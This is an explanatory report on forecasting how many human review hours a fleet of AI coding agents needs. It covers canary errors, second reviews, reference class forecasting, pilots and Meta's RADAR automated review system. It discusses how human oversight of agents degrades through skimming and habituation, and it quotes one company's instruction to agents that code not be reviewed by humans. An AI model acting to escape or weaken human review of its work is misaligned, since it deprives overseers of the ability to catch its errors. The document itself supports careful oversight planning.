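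Reviewers also spend time working out what a change is for. In the survey by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a pull request solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed. One reason may be that design is now discussed later, since 44% said authors talk to them less about design before submitting code, and 20% disagreed. If half an hour of extra review replaces a half-hour design meeting, logged review time increases but total working time doesn't. The log may also miss time that reviewers spend asking authors questions over chat.

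One interviewee said that colleagues whose code usually worked used to need less scrutiny, but that every pull request now has to be checked as if an intern had written it. Review times from when reviewers could save time by trusting the author are therefore probably a poor guide to how long agents' work takes to review, even for changes of the same size.

Planning tasks and writing instructions also reduce review capacity, because reviewers often do this work too. Suppose five reviewers each work 40 hours a week and spend six of those hours on planning and instructions. That leaves the team 170 hours for review, so a planner who counts all 200 will overstate review capacity by about 18%.

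### How a shortage gets into the forecast

When there is more work than a team can review properly, the hours it logs stop rising with demand. Suppose every change needs 12 minutes and a team has 150 review hours a week. It reviews everything anyway, by reading faster when it has to:

| Changes in the week | Hours needed | Hours logged | Logged minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 120 | 12 |
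| 750 | 150 | 150 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 9 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 150 | 7.2 |

The log averages 9.5 minutes per change over the four weeks. A model fitted to it would predict 238 hours of review for a week with 1,500 changes, but the work needs 300. Collecting more weeks like the last two would lower the average further.

The shortage can also distort estimates of how the agents' settings affect review time. If the operator switched the agents to a new model in the third week, when the fleet grew, logged review time would fall from 12 minutes to 9 and then to 7.2 after the switch. The drop could easily make the new agents' work look easier to review, although only the amount of work changed in this example.

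A planner can reduce the problem by fitting the forecast only to weeks when reviewers had time to spare, which here means the first week. That discards most of the data, and reviewers with spare time may take longer than they need. Quiet weeks may also contain easier work. Still, an estimate from a few quiet weeks is probably safer than one from a year when reviewers were overloaded.

The log can at least show warning signs of skimming. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agents' work becomes more complex. These checks take almost no effort, but the same patterns can appear when reviewers have learned the code or the agents make fewer mistakes.

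### Planting known errors

Planted errors can show whether the logged hours were enough. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries, and suggest that an organization could give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They don't report what the method costs or how often reviewers catch the planted errors.

For estimating hours, a team could use planted errors as follows:

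1. Collect real errors that caused trouble in the past, and build similar ones into copies of ordinary changes.
2. Mix these changes into the normal queue, with an automatic block so that nobody can merge them.
3. Assign some reviewers a normal load and others a lighter one, at random, and swap them after a few weeks.
4. Compare the share of planted errors caught, and the minutes spent, under each load.

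The random assignment matters because comparing long reviews with short ones would mix up cause and effect. Some reviews are long because the reviewer found something, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. If reviewers catch more errors with a lighter load, the normal load is leaving them too little time or attention.

Getting a clear answer takes a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50 under a normal load, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. If they catch 40 out of 50 under a lighter load, the rate is 20 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Reviewing the 100 changes that contain these errors would take 20 hours at 12 minutes each. If each change also takes half an hour to prepare, the whole test takes about 70 hours, a little over a third of the time needed to review the 25 agents'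 work for one week.

The main weakness is that the result depends on which errors the team plants. In the experiment, participants fixed 75% of the billing defects and 8% of the class-times defects. The same reviewers would score well on a test with errors like ignored refunds and badly on one with errors like merged classes. Past errors are a sensible source of errors to plant, but they include only those that somebody eventually noticed, and agents may make new kinds.

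The test can also change how people review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, telling a reviewer immediately about a missed canary would make the next few reviews unusually careful and raise the measured catch rate. The team could avoid this by waiting until the end of the test to discuss the results.

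Mitchell and colleagues warn that any monitoring of reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that their catch rate counts may focus on spotting canaries and pay less attention to ordinary faults. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce this risk, and a planner doesn't need individual scores.

### Reviewing a sample twice

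A team can also have a second person review a random sample of approved changes. This finds real agent errors, in the proportions they occur, without anyone having to invent them. The second reviewer should have enough time and should record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's comments, because people tend to agree with judgments they have already seen.

The planner can use second reviews to measure how many errors the first reviews missed and how long a careful review takes. If first reviews of one kind of change average 12 minutes, and second reviewers, who take 20, keep finding serious errors in the approved work, then 12 minutes is too short for that kind of change.

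A weekly second review takes more time than planting errors. Reviewing 5% of 1,000 changes again, at 30 minutes each, takes 25 hours a week, or an eighth of the fleet's 200 hours. It also needs experienced people, who are usually in short supply. A team might do it for a month after each major change to the fleet rather than all the time.

Even then, the sample may contain few faults. If 4% of approved changes have a serious fault, a sample of 50 contains two on average, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. A week in which second reviews find nothing is therefore weak evidence that few faults are being missed. Sampling more of the risky changes would find more faults, but the team would need to allow for this when estimating the overall rate.

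Second reviews also miss any error that both reviewers overlook. A standard way to estimate how many remain is a method ecologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, another independently finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two have found 25 different errors, so about five are left.

That calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a batch of changes has 120 errors, 60 as easy to find as the billing defect and 60 as hard to find as the class-times defect. Each reviewer would find about 50, and about 34 of these would be the same, because both mostly find the easy ones. The estimated total would be 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74 errors, which is 46 too few. Planting hard errors can reveal this undercount, so it makes sense to use both methods.

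Many firms could start with a simpler measure, the number of errors that reach users. Only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organizations track this. Counting these errors adds no work for reviewers, but some take months to appear and others never cause a visible failure. The count also can't show whether reviewers missed an error because they had too little time or too little knowledge.

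None of these methods alone can determine how many review hours are required, because catching more errors takes more time. Suppose a team's tests show that reviewers catch 60% of serious errors in 8 minutes per change, 75% in 12 and 80% in 20. Reviewing 1,000 changes a week would then take 133, 200 or 333 hours. Going from 75% to 80% would take another 133 hours every week, which may be worth it for a payment system but not for an internal prototype. The organization has to decide what share of errors it can tolerate missing before anyone can calculate the hours needed.

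## A worked estimate for a fleet of 40 agents

Suppose an organization plans to start 40 agents next month and has to estimate now how many reviewers it will need. Every input below is illustrative, so only the method is worth copying.

The fleet has the 25 coding agents from the earlier examples, 10 agents that update dependencies (outside code that a program relies on) and 5 agents that write reports. A person reviews every code change, one in five dependency updates and half the reports. Reviewers send back 30 of the day's 200 code changes, and each of these needs another 10 minutes.

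| Work | Outputs a day | Share reviewed | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 coding agents × 8 changes | 200 | 100% | 12 | 40 |
| 10 dependency-update agents × 12 changes | 120 | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| 5 reporting agents × 6 reports | 30 | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| Returned code changes | 30 | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 52 |

If each reviewer can give two hours a day, and the team plans for 80% utilization to keep waiting times short, each reviewer covers 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 hours of demand. The fleet then needs 52 ÷ 1.6 = 32.5 reviewers, which rounds up to 33. Two hours a day may be too much to expect, since the typical developer in Murphy-Hill's survey spends no more than that on all code review. If each reviewer can give only one hour a day, the fleet needs 65.

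The time spent reviewing the coding agents' work affects the total far more than most other inputs. Doubling the sample of dependency updates adds two hours a day. Raising the time per code change from 12 minutes to 22, the median calculated from Murphy-Hill's interviews, adds 33 hours a day and brings the total to 85.

### The outside view

The 52-hour estimate comes from thinking through the work step by step, which Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view. They recommended also taking an outside view by looking at how similar work turned out.

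Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this but had not used it when estimating. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

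Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Find a group of similar past projects, the reference class. It must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how the results in that group varied, for example how far each project's cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Compare the new project with the group and adjust its estimate.

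Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, say that a class of 20 to 30 projects is typically enough to start. They warn that the third step can reintroduce optimism, because planners tend to argue that their own project is safer than the others. In the tram project, an analysis based on expert judgment gave only a one in ten chance that costs would overrun by more than 15%. The tram overran by 52%, which was not a freak result, since 6% of the 63 light rail projects in their data overran by 143% or more.

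### A range from past errors

Jørgensen and Sjøberg's *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution* uses the same idea to calculate a range from an organization's past estimation errors. The planner chooses a measure of error that shows whether an estimate was too high or too low, selects past projects whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new estimate, sorts their errors, and reads off the values that match the desired confidence.

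The ratio of actual to estimated effort works well as the measure. (Jørgensen and Sjøberg use a slightly different one, but it puts projects in the same order and so gives the same range.) Suppose the organization has 20 past estimates with these ratios:

0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 1.9, 3.1

The median is 1.2 and the 90th percentile is 1.9. The planner multiplies the 52 hours by each:

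| | Ratio | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step estimate | 1.0 | 52 | 33 |
| Median | 1.2 | 62.4 | 39 |
| 90th percentile | 1.9 | 98.8 | 62 |

If the past is a fair guide, 39 reviewers have an even chance of being enough, and 62 have a 90% chance. The 10th percentile of 0.8 gives 41.6 hours, so the 80% range for demand is about 42 to 99 hours. A team of only 33 reviewers would have 66 hours of capacity, so its utilization would be 95% if demand were 62.4 hours and 150% if demand were 98.8 hours.

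An organization that staffs many fleets from one pool of reviewers should budget for the mean ratio of 1.33, which gives 69 hours and 44 reviewers. An organization with a single fleet has to decide how much risk of a shortage it will accept.

The top of the range is the least certain part, because it depends on only two or three past estimates. Even if all 20 are a fair sample, the second-highest ratio has a 39% chance of falling below the true 90th percentile.

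The median of 1.2 may also be too high for small tasks. The Shape of Code's *over under estimation factor for most estimates* (2022) analyzes 8,252 software tasks of at most a few hours each. People underestimated 30% of them, overestimated 33% and got 37% exactly right, so the median ratio was 1.0. However, each estimate was for a single task that the estimator could look at first. A fleet's planner has to guess the average for thousands of changes that don't exist yet, and a mistake in that average affects all of them.

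Planners should also check that they aren't counting the same problem twice. If the organization's past estimates ran low because they left out second reviews, part of the 1.2 corrects for work that the 52-hour estimate already includes. Jørgensen and Sjøberg allow planners to shift the range if they believe a past bias has gone. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's warning applies here too, so planners should do this only with evidence, such as ratios recalculated after adding second reviews to the old estimates. The team would need the slack from 80% utilization even if the estimate were perfect, so that slack isn't a second allowance for the same error.

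### How these methods did when tested

Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested their method on 145 completed software tasks, predicting a range for each task's effort from the estimation errors on similar tasks. The 90% ranges contained the actual effort 85% of the time, and the 60% ranges 58% of the time. The test was slightly easier than real forecasting, because some of the similar tasks may have been done after the task being predicted.

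They also compared the method with the judgment of 13 software professionals. Each professional estimated a 90% range for the effort each of ten tasks would take, and learned the actual effort after each one. On the last five tasks, the professionals' own ranges contained the actual effort 68% of the time. Ranges calculated from each person's earlier errors contained it 82% of the time, even though they were based on only five to nine errors.

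The calculated ranges had a better hit rate because they were much wider. For a 50-hour estimate, the typical calculated range was 140 hours wide, compared with 65 for the typical judged range. When the researchers narrowed the calculated ranges to match the judged ranges' hit rate of 68%, the calculated ranges were still about 30% wider. The professionals knew something useful about which tasks were uncertain, but the ranges they called 90% certain were right only 68% of the time.

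Calculating the range from the history works much better than showing people the history and letting them set the range. *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, describes a study in which nine teams at a software company first wrote down how far similar projects there had overrun. They then gave a minimum and maximum that they were almost sure would contain the new project's effort. Only three of the nine set a maximum close to what their own figures implied. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice their estimated effort, but set its maximum at 1.2 times the estimate for the new project. On average, the nine maximums were no higher than those of ten teams that hadn't considered past projects.

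Most tests of reference class forecasting come from construction, energy and transport. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favorable results. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, for example, the method improved cost forecasts and did best before the design was finished. After that, ordinary statistical models were more accurate. Someone planning a fleet is at a similarly early stage, with few details to put into a model.

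Some results were less favorable. Iceland's road authority already forecast well enough that it had little to gain. In a long study of one large Danish public project, the method didn't improve the estimates, because the people producing them still had their own interests. Cantarelli and colleagues also cite a concern that sponsors who expect an upward adjustment will submit a lower figure. A manager who knows someone will multiply the total by 1.2 could likewise trim 12 minutes to 10.

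A large adjustment can be hard to get funded. In Flyvbjerg's data on rail projects, planners had to add 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a 90% chance. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that many funders would accept such increases. Funders would probably also resist a request for 62 reviewers when the step-by-step estimate is 33.

### When there is no reference class

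The most serious objection is that a new kind of agent has no past cases to compare it with. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technology. The reply that most projects are new only to the people planning them was a good one for railways, but it is weaker for agents, which may be new to everyone.

Planners of fusion power plants have the same problem, since nobody has built one. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, one proposal is to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Jørgensen and Sjøberg's method also suggests an answer to the objection, because it needs past *estimates* that were about as uncertain as the new one, even if the work was different. An organization could therefore use its first forecasts for other new tools, such as how many support requests a new product would bring or how much checking an automated testing system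 would need.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because nobody can check beforehand that a forecast for agents is only as uncertain as a forecast for a support desk. One of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed found that reference class forecasting beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. When there are few past cases and nobody knows how the errors vary, Jørgensen and Sjøberg don't expect any version of their method to do well, and they recommend adding expert judgment. The first range for a new kind of agent is therefore partly a guess. It still reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 52 hours, and a pilot can soon replace it.

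### Why errors across a fleet may not cancel

The review needs of 40 agents may be easier to predict than those of one, because some agents will need more review than expected and others less. How much easier depends on whether the agents' errors have the same causes.

Suppose all 40 agents are equal, and the planner's error about each agent's review hours has a variance of σ². Any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. We can split each error into two parts:

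1. A shared part, with a variance of ρσ², is the same for every agent. Averaging over the fleet doesn't reduce it.
2. An individual part, with a variance of (1 − ρ)σ², is independent for each agent. Averaging over n agents divides its variance by n.

Adding the two gives:

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

The square root of this is the spread. With 40 independent errors, ρ is 0 and the spread of the average is √(1/40), or 16% of one agent's. With a correlation of 0.5 it is √(0.5 + 0.5/40), or 72%. The last column of the table shows the typical error in the 52-hour total if the typical error for one agent is 50%:

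| Correlation | Spread with 40 agents | Spread with 400 agents | Typical error in the 52 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 5% | 4 hours |
| 0.1 | 35% | 32% | 9 hours |
| 0.5 | 72% | 71% | 19 hours |

At a correlation of 0.5, the errors of forty agents cancel about as much as those of two independent agents, and adding hundreds more agents hardly helps. Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the error. Ihsine and Ihsine built the errors in their simulation from the same two parts, but they simulated several estimators judging one task. They also gave each estimator a fixed bias, which averaging over tasks can't reduce either.

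There are plenty of reasons to expect this correlation among agents, though there is no good measurement of it. The 25 coding agents probably run the same model. If a new version writes code that takes 15 minutes to review instead of 12, review time increases for all of them, and demand rises by 10 hours a day. An approval rule is another shared cause. If an incident leads the organization to review every dependency update instead of one in five, those reviews go from 2 hours a day to 10. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that when firms build many agents on one platform, a fault such as an overly broad set of permissions can appear in every agent at once.

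For this reason, the planner should apply the ratios of 1.2 and 1.9 to the whole estimate. They come from the totals of past projects, so they include errors that affected everything in a project. If the planner applied the 20 ratios to each agent separately and combined the 40 results as if they were equal and independent, the 90th percentile would be about 75 hours rather than 98.8.

The past ratios can have shared causes too. If eight of the 20 estimates ran low because of the same hiring freeze, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest giving such cases less weight.

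### A pilot that replaces guesses with counts

Shared errors make a fleet harder to predict, but they also make a small pilot more useful, because measuring a few agents can reveal an error that affects them all. If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5, accurately measuring eight of the 40 agents would reduce the spread of the fleet's average error from 72% to about 22% of the spread for a single agent.

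The organization could run five coding agents, two dependency agents and one reporting agent for two weeks. By the original estimate, they need 52 ÷ 5 = 10.4 hours of review a day. Ten reviewers who each give two hours would have plenty of slack, which matters because rushed reviewers would record too little time. The team would count:

- outputs per agent per day
- the share that goes to a person
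- minutes per first review, timed by the reviewers
- the share sent back, how often each output returns, and minutes per later review
- the hours each reviewer could actually give

The team should also check that reviewers are actually evaluating what they approve. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject an agent's proposals, and how many planted errors they catch. In their scheme, a firm can't say that humans approve an agent's actions if the logs show that people accept them by reflex. Including those reflexive approvals would also give the planner a misleading average review time.

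Suppose the pilot gives these results, and everything else matches the original guesses:

| Input | Guess | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per coding agent per day | 8 | 9 |
| Minutes per first review | 12 | 15 |
| Share of code changes sent back | 15% | 20% |

The 25 coding agents would then produce 225 changes a day, which would take 56.25 hours to review, plus 7.5 hours for the 45 that come back. The other agents add 7 hours, bringing the total to about 71 hours, or 45 reviewers. None of the three guesses was far off, but together they made the estimate more than a quarter too low. The new figure is well inside the original range, and the organization has it before committing to either 33 reviewers or 62.

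The five coding agents would produce 450 changes in two weeks. If review times vary as much as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 18 minutes, the measured average would typically be within a minute of the true one. The larger risk is that the pilot differs from the full fleet. People may choose easy tasks or their best reviewers for the pilot, a risk the organization can reduce by drawing tasks at random from the planned work. Five agents are also less likely than 25 to change the same code at the same time, so the organization can add agents in stages and repeat the counts at each stage.

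### A weekly check of the hit rate

Once the fleet is running, the planner should estimate the review hours needed before each week starts, with an 80% range, and then record the hours actually needed. If the ranges are right and the weeks are independent, the recorded hours should fall inside the range in about eight weeks out of ten, and the chance of five or more misses in ten weeks is 3%.

If the misses fall both above and below the ranges, the ranges are too narrow. Three weeks in a row above the range would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand, so they suggest that the estimate has become too low. The planner should correct it without waiting for ten weeks of data.

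Very wide ranges make a good hit rate easy to reach, so Jørgensen and Sjøberg also track each range's relative width, which is its width divided by the estimate. The first range for this fleet, 42 to 99 hours around an estimate of 52, has a relative width of 1.1. As records accumulate, the relative width should shrink while the hit rate stays near 80%.

The planner should keep calculating the range from recorded errors, because people are slow to learn to set good ranges. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe an experiment in which 12 software professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their ranges contained the actual effort for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. A planner who makes one forecast a week would take about seven months to make 30.

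### When to estimate again

Some changes make the old counts unreliable even if no week has gone wrong yet. Hsu and colleagues list changes after which a firm should ordinarily stop relying on its evidence that an agent is reliable. Their paper is a working draft about safety in finance and doesn't discuss review hours, but most of these changes would also alter review demand. The first five rows below adapt their list, and the last adds a change among the reviewers.

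| Event | What to count again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new software around it | Output, minutes per review, share sent back |
| A new kind of task or area of work | Every input for that work |
| Permission to take more serious actions | Share reviewed, minutes per review |
| A new approval rule, or the loss of an automatic check | Share reviewed, share sent back |
| Agents that can now pass work to each other | Output, minutes per review |
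| Experienced reviewers leave, or new ones join | Minutes per review, hours each can give |

Not every event calls for a new pilot. If only the reporting agents get a new model, the counts for the coding agents still hold. Hsu and colleagues also mention letting the evidence expire after a set number of days unless someone confirms it. A similar rule for the review estimate, with a limit of, say, three months, would catch gradual changes that nobody considers an event.

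A recount after a model change can be quick, because the 25 coding agents produce about 400 changes in two days. Timing those reviews would typically give the new average to within a minute, which is enough to notice a rise from 12 minutes to 15. The planner should also record the ratio of the hours needed after the change to the hours forecast before it. After several model changes, these ratios would start to form a reference class for the organization's own agents.

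## What organizations do when review capacity runs short

A new model or approval rule can raise review demand within a day, but finding and training reviewers takes weeks or months, so even a team that estimates carefully will sometimes run short. It can respond in several ways, including making no decision, which is the easiest.

### When nobody decides

If nobody decides how to handle the shortage, agents keep submitting work and reviewers adjust on their own. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, yet reviews took about 3.5 times as long from start to finish. Managers therefore can't assume that a long wait means careful reading.

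Easier changes don't seem to explain the rise in approvals, since the median pull request stayed the same size. Approvals also rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, and approval rates for pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell. Habituation is a plausible explanation, though approval rates alone can't show whether more faults got through.

Some reviewers cover the shortage by spending more of their working day on review. In the survey by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 34% said they now set aside more time for review, and 28% said review affected their other work at least half the time. The extra time keeps reviews from piling up, but it hides the shortage from whoever sets the budget.

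An output target can also change review without anyone deciding to change it, as He and colleagues found at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests.

In an earlier example, a team had 150 hours to review 1,000 changes that needed 200 hours, so every change got 9 minutes instead of 12, regardless of its importance. The team could instead give 750 changes the full 12 minutes and choose which 250 to review automatically, sample, postpone or never produce.

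### Automating low-risk review

Meta automated some of its reviews. Over one year, diffs per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. Diffs also roughly doubled in length, so each developer produced about three times as many lines (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1). The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

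Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system that Meta built in response. RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, can approve and merge a change without a person. An automated change goes through these stages:

1. **Source.** RADAR identifies what produced the change. If a fixed rule did, such as one that reorganizes import statements, people approve the rule once and its changes skip the individual AI review. Changes written by a language model go through the later stages one by one.
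2. **Track record.** Meta's coding agent, RACER, works from standard prompts called runbooks. Over the past 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in live services), had few changes reverted (undone after merging) or rejected by people, and merged a minimum number of changes.
3. **Exclusions.** Open-source code, code covered by financial reporting rules and code that needs extra reviews always go to a person.
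4. **Diff Risk Score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Runbooks on an approved list can use RADAR for the lowest-risk 50% of changes, and others for the lowest-risk 20%.
5. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each part into safe types, such as deleting unused code, or risky ones, such as a possible security flaw. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and a single risk signal sends the change to a person.
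6. **Tests and merging.** The change must also pass automated checks. It then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, and Meta can pause automation for any use that causes a safety incident. The settings vary within the company; one organization effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI review.

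The default is stricter for changes written by people, and only the lowest-risk 5% are eligible. If a change passes, its author can merge it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterward unless a further check waives that review.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR to review, so these rates don't show that automated review is safer than human review.

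Selecting changes by risk can by itself create a large difference in incident rates. In the paper's example, a risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 of 10,000 changes cause incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes would include 12 of them, a rate of 1.2%, and the other 9,000 would include 8, a rate of 0.09%. The unflagged changes' incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate, even if the same people reviewed both groups in the same way.

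A fair test would randomly send some of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers instead. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their assignment wasn't random. They also report that experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote is loosely worded.

The evidence on loosening the system is even weaker. Meta raised a risk threshold from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest-risk 50%, and RADAR then approved 60% of eligible changes. The paper doesn't give the approval rate before the switch, or separate incident rates for before and after.

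It also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but no time can fall by more than 100%. Houck reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%, which is the most sensible reading. Simple changes would probably close sooner than difficult ones under any system, so RADAR may not account for all of the speedup.

For budgeting, the share of review hours saved matters more than the share of changes automated, and it is usually smaller. Suppose a system like RADAR takes over the easiest 400 of a fleet's 1,000 weekly changes, at 4 minutes each. Reviewers have 40% fewer changes to read, but the review time needed falls only from 200 hours to 173. The average for the remaining changes rises from 12 minutes to more than 17, so a planner who kept using 12 would budget far too little time.

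This method doesn't work for a new fleet, because its agents have no record yet. A short clean record also proves little. If an agent has merged 300 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

Automation may also reduce the future supply of reviewers. People learn a program partly by reading colleagues' changes, and Adams and colleagues warn that wider automation could upset the balance between speed and shared knowledge. Reviewers may be less prepared for difficult changes if automation handles all the easy ones.

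Organizations disagree about how much human review to require. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also report that guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system project, and OWASP, a software security group, require human review of every pull request.

### AI review as an aid

A more cautious option is to have a person review every change with help from an AI reviewer. In the survey by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. AI had made review faster for 68% and slower for 11%.

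Yet none of the survey's four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish cause, and the interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded. Because 82% of respondents already used it, the comparison group was also small and may have been unusual.

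Review can remain difficult even when each review gets faster, if the number of changes grows. If AI cuts a review from 12 minutes to 10 but the number of changes rises by 35.7%, as in Chen and Stratton's data, 1,000 changes become 1,357 and the total review time needed rises from 200 hours to 226.

AI comments also take time to check. Of the respondents who answered these questions, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said the comments were difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Almost half worried at least half the time that relying on AI had left their own review insufficient. A planner should therefore time reviews with the AI tool in use before reducing the budget, especially since developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much time AI saves.

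### Moving work to authors

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also asked developers to pick the two most helpful strategies from those they had used or seen. The table shows eight of the 14 strategies. Its last column divides the second figure by the first, to estimate how often people who knew a strategy chose it:

| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Ranked it in their top two | Share of those who knew it |
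|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the purpose and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready, with tests passing | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Block very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | 61% |
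| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

The first two strategies move work from the reviewer to the author. Only 10% of respondents put training in their top two, but just 12% had used it or seen it used, so about 83% of those familiar with it ranked it that high. That figure probably overstates how helpful training is, because anyone who knew only two strategies would have put both in their top two. The rankings are also opinions, and the researchers note that they don't show whether a strategy is effective.

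An unattended fleet has no human author to do this work. A second agent can check the first one's changes before a person sees them, and 69% of respondents in another part of the survey had used or seen AI review before submission. Otherwise, the checking falls to whoever assigned the work. If that person spends 4 minutes on each change and saves the reviewer 5, the review log for 1,000 changes will show a saving of 83 hours, although the organization has saved only 17.

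It may still be a good trade, because the person who assigned the work already knows what the agent was supposed to do. But if the same people assign tasks and review code, the planner has to subtract the extra 67 hours from review capacity.

### Triage and deferral

Reviewers can also put off changes that aren't ready. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report on 239 practitioners, probably the same ones whose demands for more evidence they described in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Asked what makes them defer or skip an AI-written pull request, respondents most often chose these reasons:

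- a vague or generic AI-written description (65%)
- a very large change that nobody has split up (51%)
- missing tests although the program's behavior changes (51%)
- unfamiliar code without context or a reason for the change (46%)
- failing tests with no attempt to fix them (40%)

Before a person opens a change, software can check whether it is too large, lacks tests or fails them, and if so return it to the agent. Vague descriptions are harder to detect because agents can easily make them fluent.

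Passing tests shouldn't be enough to let a change skip review. Among the same respondents, 52% would probably accept a person's rewrite without further explanation if it passed the tests and was described as not changing the program's behavior, but only 20% would accept an AI's. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller.

Postponing review works when a shortage is brief, but it doesn't reduce the amount of review needed. A team that postpones 50 hours of review a week for four weeks has a backlog of 200 hours. If it then has 10 spare hours a week, clearing the backlog takes 20 weeks. Meanwhile, other changes may alter the same code, and agents may have to redo some of the work. It is often better to set an expiry date and close whatever nobody has reviewed by then.

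### Sampling

Sampling reduces the review time needed by leaving most work of one kind unreviewed. The 40-agent fleet in the worked estimate produces 600 dependency updates a week. Reviewing all of them at 5 minutes each would take 50 hours, while reviewing a random fifth would take 10.

If 1% of the updates have a serious fault, there are six faults a week, and the sample contains only one or two of them. The team saves 40 hours and lets about five faults through. So it should use sampling only for work whose faults take little time or money to undo.

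A sample is more useful for noticing that an agent has become worse. Suppose the team investigates whenever it finds four or more serious faults among the 120 updates it samples in a week. If the fault rate jumps from 1% to 5%, the team has about an 86% chance of noticing in the first week. At the old rate, it would raise a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. These figures assume reviewers find every fault in the sample. If they miss half, a jump to 5% looks like a rise to 2.5%, and the chance of noticing it in the first week falls to about 35%.

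### Limiting what agents submit

Open-source projects have less control over demand than companies do, because strangers can send them any number of changes. Some have responded with rules for AI-written contributions. A study by Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found such rules in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Of those 118 repositories, 78% allowed AI-assisted work, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

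Those rules set conditions for contributions but don't necessarily limit their number. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents proposed a soft limit on how many AI-written pull requests a contributor can have open at once, and another wanted to refuse all unsolicited ones.

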